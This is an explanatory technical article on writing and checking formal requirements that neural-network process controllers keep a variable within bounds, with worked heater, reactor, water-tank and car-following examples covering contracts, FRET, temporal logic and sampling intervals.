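# Specifying and checking that a learned controller keeps a state variable within bounds

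## Learned controllers, sampling and bounds

A controller keeps a physical process close to a desired condition by repeatedly measuring it and adjusting something that affects it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and cruise control does it for the speed of a car. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions comes from training rather than from an engineer's derivation. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on data or simulated experience. Many processes also have limits that must hold at every moment, such as that a tank must not overflow or that a car must not touch the car in front. Checking whether a learned controller respects such a limit requires first stating the limit precisely enough that any given controller either satisfies it or violates it.

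### The loop and its vocabulary

Most controllers of this kind run on a computer and act in steps. Sensors measure the state $x$, which may be one temperature or several quantities. The controller uses this measurement to compute an action $u$, such as a heater power or a valve opening. The equipment keeps that action constant for a fixed time $T$, the sampling interval, and then the cycle repeats. Engineers call this sample-and-hold.

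Between readings, the action stays fixed while the process keeps changing, so the action is based on an outdated state. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) expresses this lag as an error, the state at the last reading minus the current state. Because of this error, a rule that would keep the process safe if applied continuously may fail when a computer applies it in steps.

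The plant is the physical process under control, together with the equations that describe it. The environment is everything that affects the plant but that the controller does not choose. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate both with a heated house. The plant is the house and its heater. The environment is the outside air, whose temperature can be anywhere from −20 to 50 °C and can change by at most 5 °C per hour. They call indoor temperatures below 10 °C dangerous, so 10 °C is the lower bound. Other variables have an upper bound, or both an upper and a lower bound.

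Some illustrative arithmetic, with invented numbers for the heater and the walls, shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose the room loses heat each hour at one tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and the heater at full power adds 5 °C per hour. The controller takes a reading every half hour. It turns the heater fully on if the reading is below 12 °C and off otherwise. The worst case is a reading of exactly 12 °C on a night that stays at −20 °C. The heater is then off for half an hour and the room cools to

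$$-20 + 32\,e^{-0.05} \approx 10.4\ ^\circ\mathrm{C},$$

just inside the bound. At the next reading the heater comes on, adding 5 °C per hour against a loss of about 3, and the room warms. A room that starts at 10 °C or above therefore never falls below 10 °C, whatever the outside air does within its range. The temperatures from 10 °C upwards form an invariant set: a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside, under every allowed behaviour of the environment. With hourly readings the same rule fails, because the room can cool to about 9.0 °C before the heater responds.

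This calculation is short because the rule has a single threshold. A network that replaces the thermostat may compute a different heater power for every temperature, and nobody can find its worst case by looking at it.

### Why engineers replace a conventional controller

One conventional method, model predictive control (MPC), handles bounds directly. At each reading, a program uses a model of the plant to predict how sequences of future actions would change the current state. It searches for the sequence that minimises a cost function while keeping the predicted states within their bounds. It applies only the first action, then solves the problem again at the next reading. The bound is an explicit constraint in the optimisation, so an engineer can locate it.

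The drawback of model predictive control (MPC) is its computing time. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) used a laptop to time an MPC program and a network that imitates it, for two simulated plants. For a chemical reactor with a reading every 30 seconds, the optimisation took 20.73 milliseconds on average and the network 0.59, about 35 times less. This gain hardly matters on a laptop, since even the slowest optimisation finished in 86 milliseconds, but it would matter on a small embedded processor. For a drone moving vertically, with a reading every 50 milliseconds, the optimisation took 42 milliseconds on average but 214 at worst, more than four sampling intervals, while the network never needed more than 2.

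According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of how the two methods combine, the solver's computation time is a significant limitation in many real applications and is potentially unbounded for more complex problems. Hose and colleagues (2023) write in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* that it is difficult to certify a limit on that time in advance for general nonlinear plants. A feedforward network avoids this problem because it performs the same amount of arithmetic at every reading.

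To make the network, engineers run the MPC program offline on many states, record the action it computes for each, and train the network to reproduce those actions. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes early work on this method, then almost two decades of little attention, and a revival around 2018. CERN has a network that imitates MPC for cooling towers.

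Reinforcement learning is the other common way to train a controller, and it needs no MPC program to copy. A training program tries actions in a simulator, scores the results with a numerical reward and adjusts the network towards actions that score higher. If training includes a bound at all, it is usually as a penalty in the reward, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that penalty.

*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) examines 62 controllers in Simulink, a block-diagram program widely used for control design. Half were conventional and half AI-enabled, and 23 of the 31 AI-enabled ones used deep reinforcement learning. Blocks that enforce limits, such as those that clip a signal to a permitted range, had largely disappeared from the AI-enabled designs, although practitioners in the accompanying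 survey expect to find them. The models came from open repositories, vendor examples and competition benchmarks, so the finding represents published designs better than operating plants. A clipping block limits only the signal that passes through it, so keeping the heater power within its range does not ensure that the room stays above 10 °C. But without such blocks, a limit that used to appear in the diagram may now appear only in the training setup.

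### What a test can and cannot establish

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues separate functional requirements from safety requirements. For example, a requirement that a temperature settle around 30 °C is functional, while a requirement that it never rise above 60 °C is a safety requirement. Average performance is good evidence that a controller meets a functional requirement but poor evidence that it keeps a variable within bounds, because a brief excursion outside the bounds violates the safety requirement but barely changes the average.

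Imitation training commonly minimises the mean squared difference between the network's actions and the recorded ones, but a good average score does not reveal the largest error. In the drone controller of Alsmeier and colleagues, the network reached an R² score of 0.9999 on 10,000 fresh validation points, where 1 is a perfect match. Its largest error over the 1.2 million training points was 1.92 newtons, on a thrust range from −30 to 30. That is about ten times the mean error along the simulated flights. It did no harm because the designers had built the underlying MPC to tolerate errors of up to 3 newtons.

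Simulation is a more direct test because it runs the plant and the controller together. For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues required four concentrations to stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. They simulated 100 runs of 160 steps each, 16,000 states in all, deliberately starting some runs near the edge of the permitted region, and observed no violation. This is a reasonable test, but it samples only finitely many points in a continuous four-dimensional space. The points within a run also depend on one another, so the number of independent trials is nearer to 100. If all 100 starting states had been independent random draws, the absence of violations would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per cent of runs.

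Random sampling also does not target the cases most likely to fail. In the heater example, the dangerous case needs both a reading just at the threshold and a night that stays at the cold end of its range, and random weather seldom supplies both. With a network, small changes in the input can also lead to unexpected outputs, as Fink and colleagues stress, and ordinary sensor noise is enough to cause such changes. A good result at one state therefore does not guarantee a good result at a neighboring state, unless something is known about how fast the network's output can change.

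A specification is a statement that is true or false of each possible behaviour of the system. A test runs the system from one state under one behaviour of the environment and checks whether the specification holds for that run. A proof establishes that it holds for all allowed states and environment behaviours. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan use "verification" to mean the search for a proof. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, which is a single starting state and input for which the specification fails. Either search can end without settling whether the specification always holds. A thousand failed attempts to find a counterexample do not prove the specification, and a verification program that stops without finding a proof has not shown that the controller is unsafe.

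How can a finite calculation cover infinitely many states? The reactor offers one answer. Alsmeier and colleagues first designed an MPC program that keeps its guarantees even if the action it computes is off by as much as 0.05 mol/L. What remained was to show that the network never strays further than that from the MPC action. They did so with Lipschitz constants, numbers that cap how fast a function's output can change as its input moves. They took 3.15 for the MPC program and 3.5 for the network, and they allowed an error of 0.01 at the training points. If every state lies within a distance of 0.0060 of some training point, the error anywhere is at most

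$$0.01 + (3.15 + 3.5) \times 0.0060 \approx 0.05.$$

Covering the region that densely took 6,417,883 training points for four state variables, and the number grows exponentially as variables are added.

The theorem is proven, but not all the premises needed to apply it to this reactor are. The network's constant is a true upper limit, computed from its weights and enforced during training. The MPC program's constant is an estimate from slopes at 10,000 sampled points, which may not include the steepest. The whole argument also depends on an invariant set, the region where the MPC problem has a solution, and this region is estimated from a grid. Finally, the theorem requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth stretch of the MPC rule, and the authors concede that dense coverage alone does not ensure this. The evidence for the reactor is therefore a test with no failures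 and a conditional proof. The proof is worth more, because an engineer can list which premises would have to be false for it to fail.

### The requirement in words and as a formula

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, observes that nearly every verification effort needs a specification first, whatever technique follows. For a state variable with bounds, the basic specification in words is this: for every allowed state $x$ and every allowed environment behaviour $w$, the variable stays within $[lo, hi]$ at all times from now to $T$. As a formula:

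$$\forall x \in X,\ \ \forall w \in W,\ \ \forall t \in [0,T]: \quad lo \,\le\, y(t;\, x,\, \pi(x),\, w) \,\le\, hi.$$

Here "now" is the moment of a reading. $X$ is the set of states in which the requirement applies, and $W$ is the set of environment behaviours, each a curve over the whole interval. The network $\pi$ computes the action $\pi(x)$ from the reading, and the equipment holds that action until time $T$. The plant's equations determine $y(t; x, \pi(x), w)$, the value of the bounded variable at time $t$ after the reading.

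For the heater, $X$ contains all room temperatures from 10 °C upwards, and $W$ contains every outside-temperature curve that stays between −20 and 50 °C and changes by no more than 5 °C per hour. The lower bound is 10 °C, and there is no upper bound. The thermostat satisfies the formula when $T$ is half an hour, but not when $T$ is one hour. A counterexample for one hour is a reading of 12 °C with an outside temperature that stays at −20 °C. Replacing the thermostat with a network changes only $\pi$ in the statement.

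The requirement applies only to the allowed conditions in $W$. A night of −25 °C lies outside $W$, so a room that freezes on such a night does not violate the requirement. Engineers who want to make this dependence explicit write the requirement as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the environment is assumed to do and what the system guarantees under that assumption.

"At all times" is just as important a part of the requirement, and it is easy to leave out of a check. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests verification tools on nine benchmarks from an annual competition, including one in which a car must keep its distance from a braking car ahead. The benchmarks were specified in continuous time, but the tests used step-by-step approximations of the plant equations, as the organisers had advised. A check on such a model covers only the states at the steps. The reactor theorem is limited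 in the same way, since it covers only the concentrations at the readings, which are half a minute apart. A concentration that rises above its limit and falls back before the next reading breaks the requirement as written above, but a check confined to the readings would not detect it.

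## Writing the requirement: threshold form and contract form

To turn the general formula for a bounded variable into a requirement for a real plant, an engineer has to specify the allowed states, the allowed environment behaviours, the interval and the limits. The requirement also has to cover two things that are easy to forget. It must account for sensor error, because the controller acts on a reading that differs from the true state. It must also ensure that the interval ends in a state from which the controller can get safely through the next interval.

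There appears to be no standard catalogue of templates for such requirements. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues note that researchers had written surprisingly little about what to specify for a network, despite growing interest in verifying networks. The threshold form and the contract form combine elements of contract theory, requirement languages and verification papers.

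### The fields of the template

An example reactor, with invented numbers, shows what goes into each field. The contents of a stirred tank must never exceed 60 °C. A pump adds reagent in short doses, each of which heats the contents by up to 1.5 °C almost at once. A water jacket removes heat at a rate that the controller sets at each reading and holds until the next. Over that interval, the jacket can cool the tank by 0 to 2 °C.

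| Field | Entry for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Variable | temperature of the contents, $y$ |
| Bound | at most 60 °C |
| Operating region | $y$ at most 58 °C at the moment of a reading |
| Sampling interval | 30 seconds, with constant cooling |
| Environment assumption | at most one dose per interval, heating the tank by at most 1.5 °C |
| Measurement error | reading within 0.5 °C of $y$ |
| End of the interval | $y$ at most 58 °C again |

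The last field ensures that each interval ends in the region where the requirement applies again. Without it, a controller could let the tank drift to 59.9 °C by the end of an interval and still comply, but the next dose would then break the limit whatever the controller did. A controller that always cools the tank by 1.5 °C per interval meets the requirement. If the tank starts at 58 °C, a dose right after the reading raises it to 59.5 °C, and the jacket brings it back to 58 °C by the next reading. An engineer has to calculate the 58 °C figure from the dose size and the length of the interval.

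In the threshold form, the environment assumption and the measurement error stay in the plant model, and the requirement is a single sentence:

> If the reactor is at or below 58 °C at a reading, it stays at or below 60 °C for the next 30 seconds and is at or below 58 °C at the next reading.

The contract form states the same requirement as a pair:

The contract's assumption is that the reactor starts at or below 58 °C, at most one dose arrives between readings, no dose heats the reactor by more than 1.5 °C, and every reading is within 0.5 °C of the true temperature. Its guarantee is that the reactor never exceeds 60 °C and is at or below 58 °C at every reading.

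With the same numbers, a controller that acts only on the current reading satisfies both forms or neither, but the contract form makes the assumptions about the environment visible to readers and tools. Roehm, Gmehlich and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Examples of Formal Specifications for Test Case Generation*, describe requirements from the car-parts maker Bosch in contract form, with a precondition on the environment and a postcondition on the system. They advise against hiding assumptions about disturbances in the system model. Testing tools cannot easily use an assumption that exists only in the model, and different requirements may need different assumptions, so engineers may have to maintain several versions of one model. The threshold form is shorter and suits a plant with one model and one requirement. If a second team supplies the doses, the contract form is better because it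 states what that team must deliver.

### Structured English and temporal logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) sits between plain English and mathematics. Its users write requirements in a restricted English with fixed fields, and the tool generates a logical formula from each sentence. As Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, explain, the pattern is scope, condition, component, "shall", timing, response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, list a further optional field for a probability. In this pattern, the reactor's threshold form takes two sentences:

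```
in production mode whenever (reading & temperature <= 58)
Reactor shall for 30 seconds satisfy temperature <= 60

in production mode whenever reading
Reactor shall immediately satisfy temperature <= 58
```

The scope is the production mode, the condition is a reading taken inside the operating region, the component is the reactor, and the timing is one sampling interval. The second sentence covers the end of the interval, when the next reading is taken. It also applies to the first reading, so the starting temperature must be at most 58 °C.

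For the contract form, the author can define a variable that is true as long as every dose and every reading so far has kept within its limits:

```
whenever assumptions_held
Reactor shall immediately satisfy
temperature <= 60 & (reading => temperature <= 58)
```

FRET can translate such sentences into contracts for Kind 2, a program that tries to prove them for a model of the system.

Temporal logic expresses the same content with symbols for time. In signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary continuously, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times from now on" and $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "at all times between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now". If $r$ is true at the moment of a reading, the threshold form becomes

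$$\mathbf{G}\big[(r \wedge y \le 58) \Rightarrow \big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(y \le 60)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[30,30]}\,(y \le 58)\big)\big].$$

For the contract form, let $a$ be true whenever the doses and the sensor are within their assumed limits:

$$\big(y(0) \le 58 \ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,a\big) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\big[\,y \le 60 \ \wedge\ (r \Rightarrow y \le 58)\big].$$

Several of FRET's conventions can mislead someone writing a bound. FRET interprets an empty timing field as "eventually", so "Reactor shall satisfy temperature <= 60" holds for any reactor that is at or below 60 °C at least once, even if it is hotter the rest of the time. "Whenever" applies at every time point where the condition is true, but "upon" applies only when the condition becomes true. If a reactor starts at 50 °C and stays below 58 °C for a month, "upon temperature <= 58" would enforce its limit only for the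 first 30 seconds.

The tool also represents time as a sequence of discrete points. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that "immediately" means at the same logical time point as the trigger and does not establish that a physical robot reacts without delay. Similarly, a requirement that a bound "always" holds covers only the time points in the model, which may be only the times of the readings.

FRET has no quantifiers, so a requirement cannot include the phrase "for every dose pattern". In the inspection-rover study that Farrell and colleagues describe, seven requirements needed stand-in variables, which the team replaced with real quantifiers in the generated contracts. This is less of a problem for the reactor, because the verification program checks all runs of the model, so the requirement itself does not need a quantifier.

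### Implementing, refining and combining contracts

Contracts came into control engineering from software design. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, define them for systems that advance in discrete steps. A system receives an input signal $d$ and produces an output signal $y$, each a whole sequence over time. A contract is a pair $(\mathcal{D}, \Omega)$. The assumption $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of input signals, and the guarantee $\Omega$ is a set of input-output pairs. A system satisfies, or implements, the contract if

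$$\text{for every } d \in \mathcal{D} \text{ and every output } y \text{ the system can produce from } d: \quad (d,y) \in \Omega.$$

The guarantee may refer to the input. A distance requirement needs this because the distance depends on where the other car is. The definition doesn't refer to the system's internal state, so an engineer can write the contract before anyone designs the controller's internals.

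Because the assumption covers the whole input signal, an oversized dose next week could, on its own, excuse an overheated tank today. A controller cannot exploit this, because it does not know what will happen next week. The verification method of Sharf and colleagues makes this precise by requiring the assumption to be extendable, meaning that any input that has met it so far has some continuation that still meets it. Then a system that breaks the guarantee today also breaks it for some input that meets the assumption forever, so the system fails the contract.

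Besselink, Johansson and van der Schaft (2018), in *Contracts as specifications for dynamical systems in driving variable form*, define contracts for linear systems in continuous time. The assumption and the guarantee are themselves dynamical systems. An environment is compatible if the assumption system can reproduce all its behaviour, and an implementation, here the controlled system, must meet the guarantee when combined with any compatible environment. Besselink and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the implementation with the assumption system, because that system is itself the most permissive compatible environment.

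One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. In the notation of Sharf and colleagues, $(\mathcal{D}_1, \Omega_1)$ refines $(\mathcal{D}_2, \Omega_2)$ if $\mathcal{D}_1 \supseteq \mathcal{D}_2$ and every pair in $\Omega_1$ whose input lies in $\mathcal{D}_2$ is also in $\Omega_2$. Any system that satisfies the first contract then also satisfies the second. For the reactor, if everything else is unchanged, a contract that tolerates doses of up to 2 °C and guarantees a limit of 59 °C refines the contract for 1.5 °C and 60 °C.

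Contracts can be combined when one component's output is the next component's input. Suppose a dosing unit feeds the reactor, and its contract guarantees, for any recipe the operator may enter, at most one dose per interval and at most 1.5 °C of heating per dose. The reactor's contract assumes exactly this about doses, so together the two contracts guarantee the temperature limit for every permitted recipe. The combined assumption includes only inputs for which every output the first contract allows satisfies the second contract's assumption. If the dosing unit's contract allows 2 °C of heating per dose whatever the recipe, no recipe meets this condition. The combined assumption is then empty, so the combined contract is true but guarantees nothing for any recipe.

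Sharf and colleagues define this combination for chains only. A controller and its plant form a loop, in which each one's output is the other's input, so an engineer cannot use the rule to verify the network and the reactor separately and then combine the results. In their example, they treat the car and its controller as one component.

### Checking a linear contract on two cars

In that example, one car follows another along a single lane. The leader has position $p_2$ and speed $v_2$, the follower has $p_1$ and $v_1$, and the model advances in steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. The assumption is that the leader's position and speed obey the ordinary laws of motion and that its acceleration stays between −9.8 and 9.8 m/s². The guarantee is a headway of $h = 2$ seconds:

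$$p_2 - p_1 - h\,v_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{at every step.}$$

The follower sets its acceleration by the rule

$$a_1 = \frac{p_2-p_1}{h\,\Delta t} - \left(\frac1h+\frac1{\Delta t}\right)v_1 + \frac{v_2}{h} - 1\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Everything here is linear apart from constant terms, so linear programming can do the check. A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard solvers do this quickly. Sharf and colleagues maximize the amount by which the follower violates the guarantee. The first program computes the worst violation at the start, assuming the follower begins with enough headway, and the maximum is 0. The second computes the worst violation at the next step, assuming the guarantee holds now, and the maximum is −0.2. Neither value is positive, so by induction the follower satisfies the guarantee at the start and at every later step.

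The second answer is simple enough to confirm by hand. Substituting the rule for $a_1$ into the next step's margin cancels every position and speed:

$$(p_2 + \Delta t\,v_2) - (p_1 + \Delta t\,v_1) - h\,(v_1 + \Delta t\,a_1) = h\,\Delta t \times 1\ \text{m/s}^2 = 0.2\ \text{m}.$$

The margin after one step is always exactly 0.2 metres. The leader's acceleration does not appear in the result, so the proof does not use the limit of 9.8 m/s².

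The calculation also reveals a weakness in the model, which sets no limit on the follower's acceleration. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary leader 60 metres ahead. The headway is exactly 2 seconds, so the guarantee holds, but the rule requires braking at 16 m/s², well beyond the 9.8 m/s² that the model allows the leader. The proof is valid for the equations, but a real car could not brake that hard. Adding a braking limit would make the rule nonlinear, and the method would no longer apply as it stands. A neural network is also nonlinear, so replacing the rule with one would require the more complex tools that researchers have built for verifying neural networks.

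A second pair of linear programs checks refinement. One contract allows the leader 9.8 m/s² and guarantees a headway of 2 seconds, and the other allows 9.5 m/s² and guarantees 1.9 seconds. The reported answers are −0.03 and 0, so the first contract should refine the second. But the printed program swaps the two cars in the headway condition. Once this is corrected, the refinement holds only if the follower never reverses, which neither contract requires. For example, if the follower's speed is −10 m/s and the gap is −20 metres (the follower is already past the leader), the 2-second condition holds and the 1.9-second condition fails. Adding $v_1 \ge 0$ to the first guarantee fixes the problem.

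### The order of the quantifiers

A requirement can serve two different questions, and the formulas for them differ only in their quantifiers. Let $\varphi(x,u,w)$ stand for the whole condition on one interval: starting from state $x$, with action $u$ and environment behaviour $w$, the variable stays within its bound throughout and the state ends in the operating region. For a finished controller $\pi$, the question is the familiar one, now with the end of the interval included:

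$$\forall x \in X\ \ \forall w \in W:\ \varphi(x, \pi(x), w).$$

Before training, an engineer may want to know whether any controller could succeed:

$$\forall x \in X\ \ \exists u\ \ \forall w \in W:\ \varphi(x, u, w).$$

For every state, there must be an action that keeps the variable within bounds whatever the environment does. If any state lacks such an action, further training is pointless, and the engineer has to change the bound, the interval or the equipment. Meeting this condition shows that a suitable controller exists, but a particular network may still violate the bounds.

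The action $u$ has to come before the environment behaviour $w$ in this formula, because the controller chooses $u$ before the interval unfolds. Suppose the product also needs a temperature between 57 and 58 °C at every reading, and the reactor is now at 57.5 °C. The right action is no cooling if there is no dose, and cooling by 1.5 °C if there is a full dose, so the version with "for all $w$ there is a $u$" is true. But the controller has to set the cooling without information about whether a dose will come. Whatever cooling it sets, the two possible end temperatures are 1.5 °C apart, and a band 1 °C wide cannot contain both. The version that matches the plant, "there is a $u$ such that for all $w$", is therefore false.

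Measurement error adds another quantifier. The controller chooses its action from a reading $z$, and that action must work for every true state the reading could stand for:

$$\forall z\ \ \exists u\ \ \forall x \text{ within } 0.5\ ^\circ\text{C of } z\ \ \forall w \in W:\ \varphi(x, u, w).$$

The uncertainty about the present temperature is now 1 °C and the uncertainty about the dose is 1.5 °C, so a controller that uses only the current reading needs a band at least 2.5 °C wide.

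FRET has a related check, called realisability, which tests whether any implementation could satisfy a set of requirements all at once. Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to requirements for a robot that helps people dress, and found a real contradiction. One requirement had the robot confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, while two others had it use several input channels before confirming if speech was incomplete or drowned out by noise. In four of the six categories, the requirements also failed the check at the first time point, which the team attributes to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state. The reactor's contract avoids this problem by stating the starting temperature. The check timed out on several groups of requirements, and it does not account for probabilities. It also covers the physics of the plant only as far as the requirements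 describe it.

### Who writes what, and about which system

Few people know a plant's hazards, its control equations and temporal logic equally well. Fink and colleagues therefore divide the work among three specialists, drawing on three recent standards documents on machine learning and safety. A functional safety engineer starts from a risk analysis and defines the high-level requirement, for instance that the reactor must not overheat. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification with a variable, a limit and operating conditions. A formal-methods expert encodes the specification in a notation the verification tool accepts. They usually repeat these steps several times, because a failed check may reveal a fault in the specification as easily as one in the controller. Process plants cannot take the whole procedure from their own safety standard, IEC 61511, because it does not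 cover neural networks for safety instrumented systems.

In the dressing-robot study, Chakraborty and colleagues spent ten weeks turning 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct formal ones, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Much of that discussion went into defining words that had seemed clear. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert supplied these numbers from experience in the laboratory. A formal-methods expert working alone could have written well-formed formulas with the wrong numbers.

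Before encoding a property, the expert has to know which system it describes. Fink and colleagues distinguish static from temporal properties. A static property concerns the network alone, as a function from inputs to outputs. An example is "At every reading of 57.5 °C or more, the network sets at least 1.5 °C of cooling." A temporal property, such as "The reactor never exceeds 60 °C," concerns the whole loop of network and plant. Tools for static properties do not in general work on temporal ones, although an engineer can sometimes find a static property that ensures the temporal one.

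Even a static property must be encoded carefully. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual kind of property as $\forall x: P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$, where $f$ is the network, $P$ a condition on its input and $Q$ a condition on its output. VNN-LIB, the format most tools accept, can only express whether an input exists that meets given conditions. The user must therefore negate the property by hand and have the tool search for a reading of at least 57.5 °C with cooling below 1.5 °C. The property holds if the tool proves that no such reading exists. A user who forgets the negation will mistake a harmless example for a failure. Newer languages such as Vehicle accept the "for all" directly.

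Some properties require that a network can produce a certain output, rather than that it always avoids one. For a cooling tower at CERN, engineers wanted to know whether the network could command a fan speed in a certain range. Fink and colleagues describe how to express this as the opposite claim, that every input gives a speed outside the range. A counterexample to that claim is an input that produces the desired speed, which shows that the network can reach it.

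Seshia and colleagues survey a wider range of properties that people specify for networks, including robustness (a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output), monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output), fairness, assumptions about the distribution of inputs, and requirements on the whole system. The reactor's limit is a requirement on the whole system. It is also a trace property, meaning that a single recorded run is enough to show a violation, whereas detecting a failure of monotonicity requires comparing two inputs. Such comparisons can be useful evidence about a network, but they do not replace the bound. A network that cools harder as the reactor gets hotter is monotone, but it may still cool too little at every temperature. Seshia and colleagues similarly consider robustness insufficient unless somebody connects it to its effect on the overall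 system.

### How the wording goes wrong

A controller usually passes the check for a badly worded requirement, so the mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Under the requirement "the temperature shall not exceed 60 °C at any reading", a controller could add a dose just after each reading, raising the reactor to 61.5 °C, and then cool it by 1.5 °C before the next. Every logged reading would be 60 °C, even though the reactor exceeded its limit between readings. Replacing "at any reading" with "throughout the interval" rules this out.

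An assumption can be so strong that no real environment meets it. If the reactor's contract assumes that every reading equals the true temperature, a proof may be correct and still not apply to any reactor with a real sensor. Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose one engineer assumes that each dose heats the tank by at most 1.5 °C, and a colleague later adds the assumption that every interval brings a two-litre dose, which heats the tank by 1.8 °C. No environment behaviour satisfies both, so the set $W$ is empty and every controller meets the contract, even one that never cools. Checking that a recorded day of normal operation satisfies the assumption helps guard against both mistakes. Testing a deliberately bad controller against the contract also helps, because if it passes, the requirement is at fault.

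A controller may also comply by doing nothing useful. Seshia and colleagues give this formula for an emergency braking system, where $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance:

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{vehicle moving} \Rightarrow \text{distance to obstacle} > \Delta].$$

A controller can keep a state variable within bounds without doing anything useful, as a car that never moves does. A reactor controller that always cools at full power satisfies the 60 °C limit, but it stops the reaction. Loosening the bound would not help, because that controller would still satisfy it. The specification needs a separate functional requirement, such as reaching 50 °C within twenty minutes of start-up, and the same controller must meet both.

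Sometimes the plant meets a requirement without the controller having to do anything, which is harmless in a proof but unhelpful in testing. Roehm and colleagues discuss a motor whose torque must come down to within 10 per cent of a new limit in less than 10 milliseconds after the limit drops. Once the motor has reached its target position, its torque is nearly zero and the requirement holds automatically. For verification they would keep the general requirement, which covers those cases without extra work. For generating tests they restrict it to the time when the motor is still moving, because the other runs don't test the controller.

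A requirement's wording can also leave some moments uncovered. Another of their examples requires an output to stay within a tolerance of a reference signal while the reference is constant, and to reach the new reference value within a set time after the reference changes. Each part is clear, but at some moments between the change and the deadline, the output has no upper or lower limit. Engineers usually fill such a gap from experience, without noticing it. A verification program checks only the formula, so it would accept an output that spikes to any height during the gap.

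## Choosing the bound, the disturbance range and the sampling interval

A well-worded requirement with the wrong numbers can be impossible to meet, or it can rest on assumptions that the plant does not satisfy. The bound, the disturbance range and the sampling interval depend on one another, so an engineer has to choose them together. A single water tank with invented numbers is an example simple enough to work through by hand.

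The tank has a constant cross-section of $A = 2$ m². Its level $h$ must stay between 1 and 3 m, because the outlet pump draws in air below 1 m and the tank overflows above 3 m. Water flows in at a rate $d$ that can vary freely between 0.02 and 0.06 m³/s. The controller reads the level every $T = 20$ seconds and sets the outflow $u$, which the pump holds until the next reading.

### The action limits

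The level changes at the rate $(d-u)/A$. It ends the interval highest if the inflow stays at 0.06 m³/s throughout, and lowest if the inflow stays at 0.02. The level therefore ends within its bound, whatever the inflow does, if

$$h + \frac{(0.06-u)\,T}{A} \le 3 \quad\text{and}\quad h + \frac{(0.02-u)\,T}{A} \ge 1.$$

In both extreme cases the level moves in a straight line, so if it starts and ends within the bound, it also stays there in between. Every other inflow produces a level between these two lines. Solving for $u$ gives the action limits, the smallest and largest action that keep the variable within its bound under every allowed environment behaviour:

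$$0.06 - \frac{A(3-h)}{T} \;\le\; u \;\le\; 0.02 + \frac{A(h-1)}{T}.$$

| Level at the reading | Smallest outflow (m³/s) | Largest outflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2.9 m | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 m | 0.06 | 0.22 |

A negative lower limit means only that the pump may be off. At 1 m the pump must remove no more than the smallest possible inflow, and at 3 m it must remove at least the largest possible inflow. A controller meets the requirement exactly when its outflow lies between the lower and upper limits at every level from 1 to 3 m.

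### The longest workable interval

A suitable action exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. When the two are compared, the level $h$ cancels out:

$$T \;\le\; \frac{A\,(3-1)}{0.06-0.02} = 100\ \text{s}.$$

The numerator is the volume of water between the two level limits, and the denominator is the width of the inflow range. A tighter bound of 1.5 to 2.5 m would halve the longest interval to 50 seconds, and so would an inflow range twice as wide.

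With a sampling interval of 150 seconds, no controller can keep the tank safe. When the level is 2 m, the pump must remove at least 0.047 m³/s in case the inflow is high and at most 0.033 m³/s in case it is low, and no single outflow does both. But for any given inflow, an outflow equal to its average over the interval would keep the level within 0.75 m of 2 m. A requirement would therefore accept the 150-second interval if its quantifiers were in the wrong order, so that it required a safe outflow for each inflow rather than one outflow that is safe for every inflow.

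An interval just under the maximum is also a poor choice for a learned controller. At exactly 100 seconds, only one outflow is safe at each level, $u = 0.02\,h$, and the network would have to output it exactly. At 80 seconds, the lowest and highest safe outflows are 0.01 m³/s apart, so a network that aims for the middle can be off by up to 0.005 m³/s. At 20 seconds, it can be off by up to 0.08 m³/s, as long as the pump can deliver the whole range.

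### Sensor error, delay and the pump

Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m in either direction. For a reading $z$, the true level may be as high as $z + 0.05$ or as low as $z - 0.05$, and one outflow has to be safe for both. The action limits become

$$0.06 - \frac{A(2.95-z)}{T} \;\le\; u \;\le\; 0.02 + \frac{A(z-1.05)}{T},$$

and the longest interval falls to $2 \times 1.9 / 0.04 = 95$ seconds. With readings every 20 seconds, the smallest safe outflow at a reading of 2.9 m rises from 0.05 to 0.055 m³/s.

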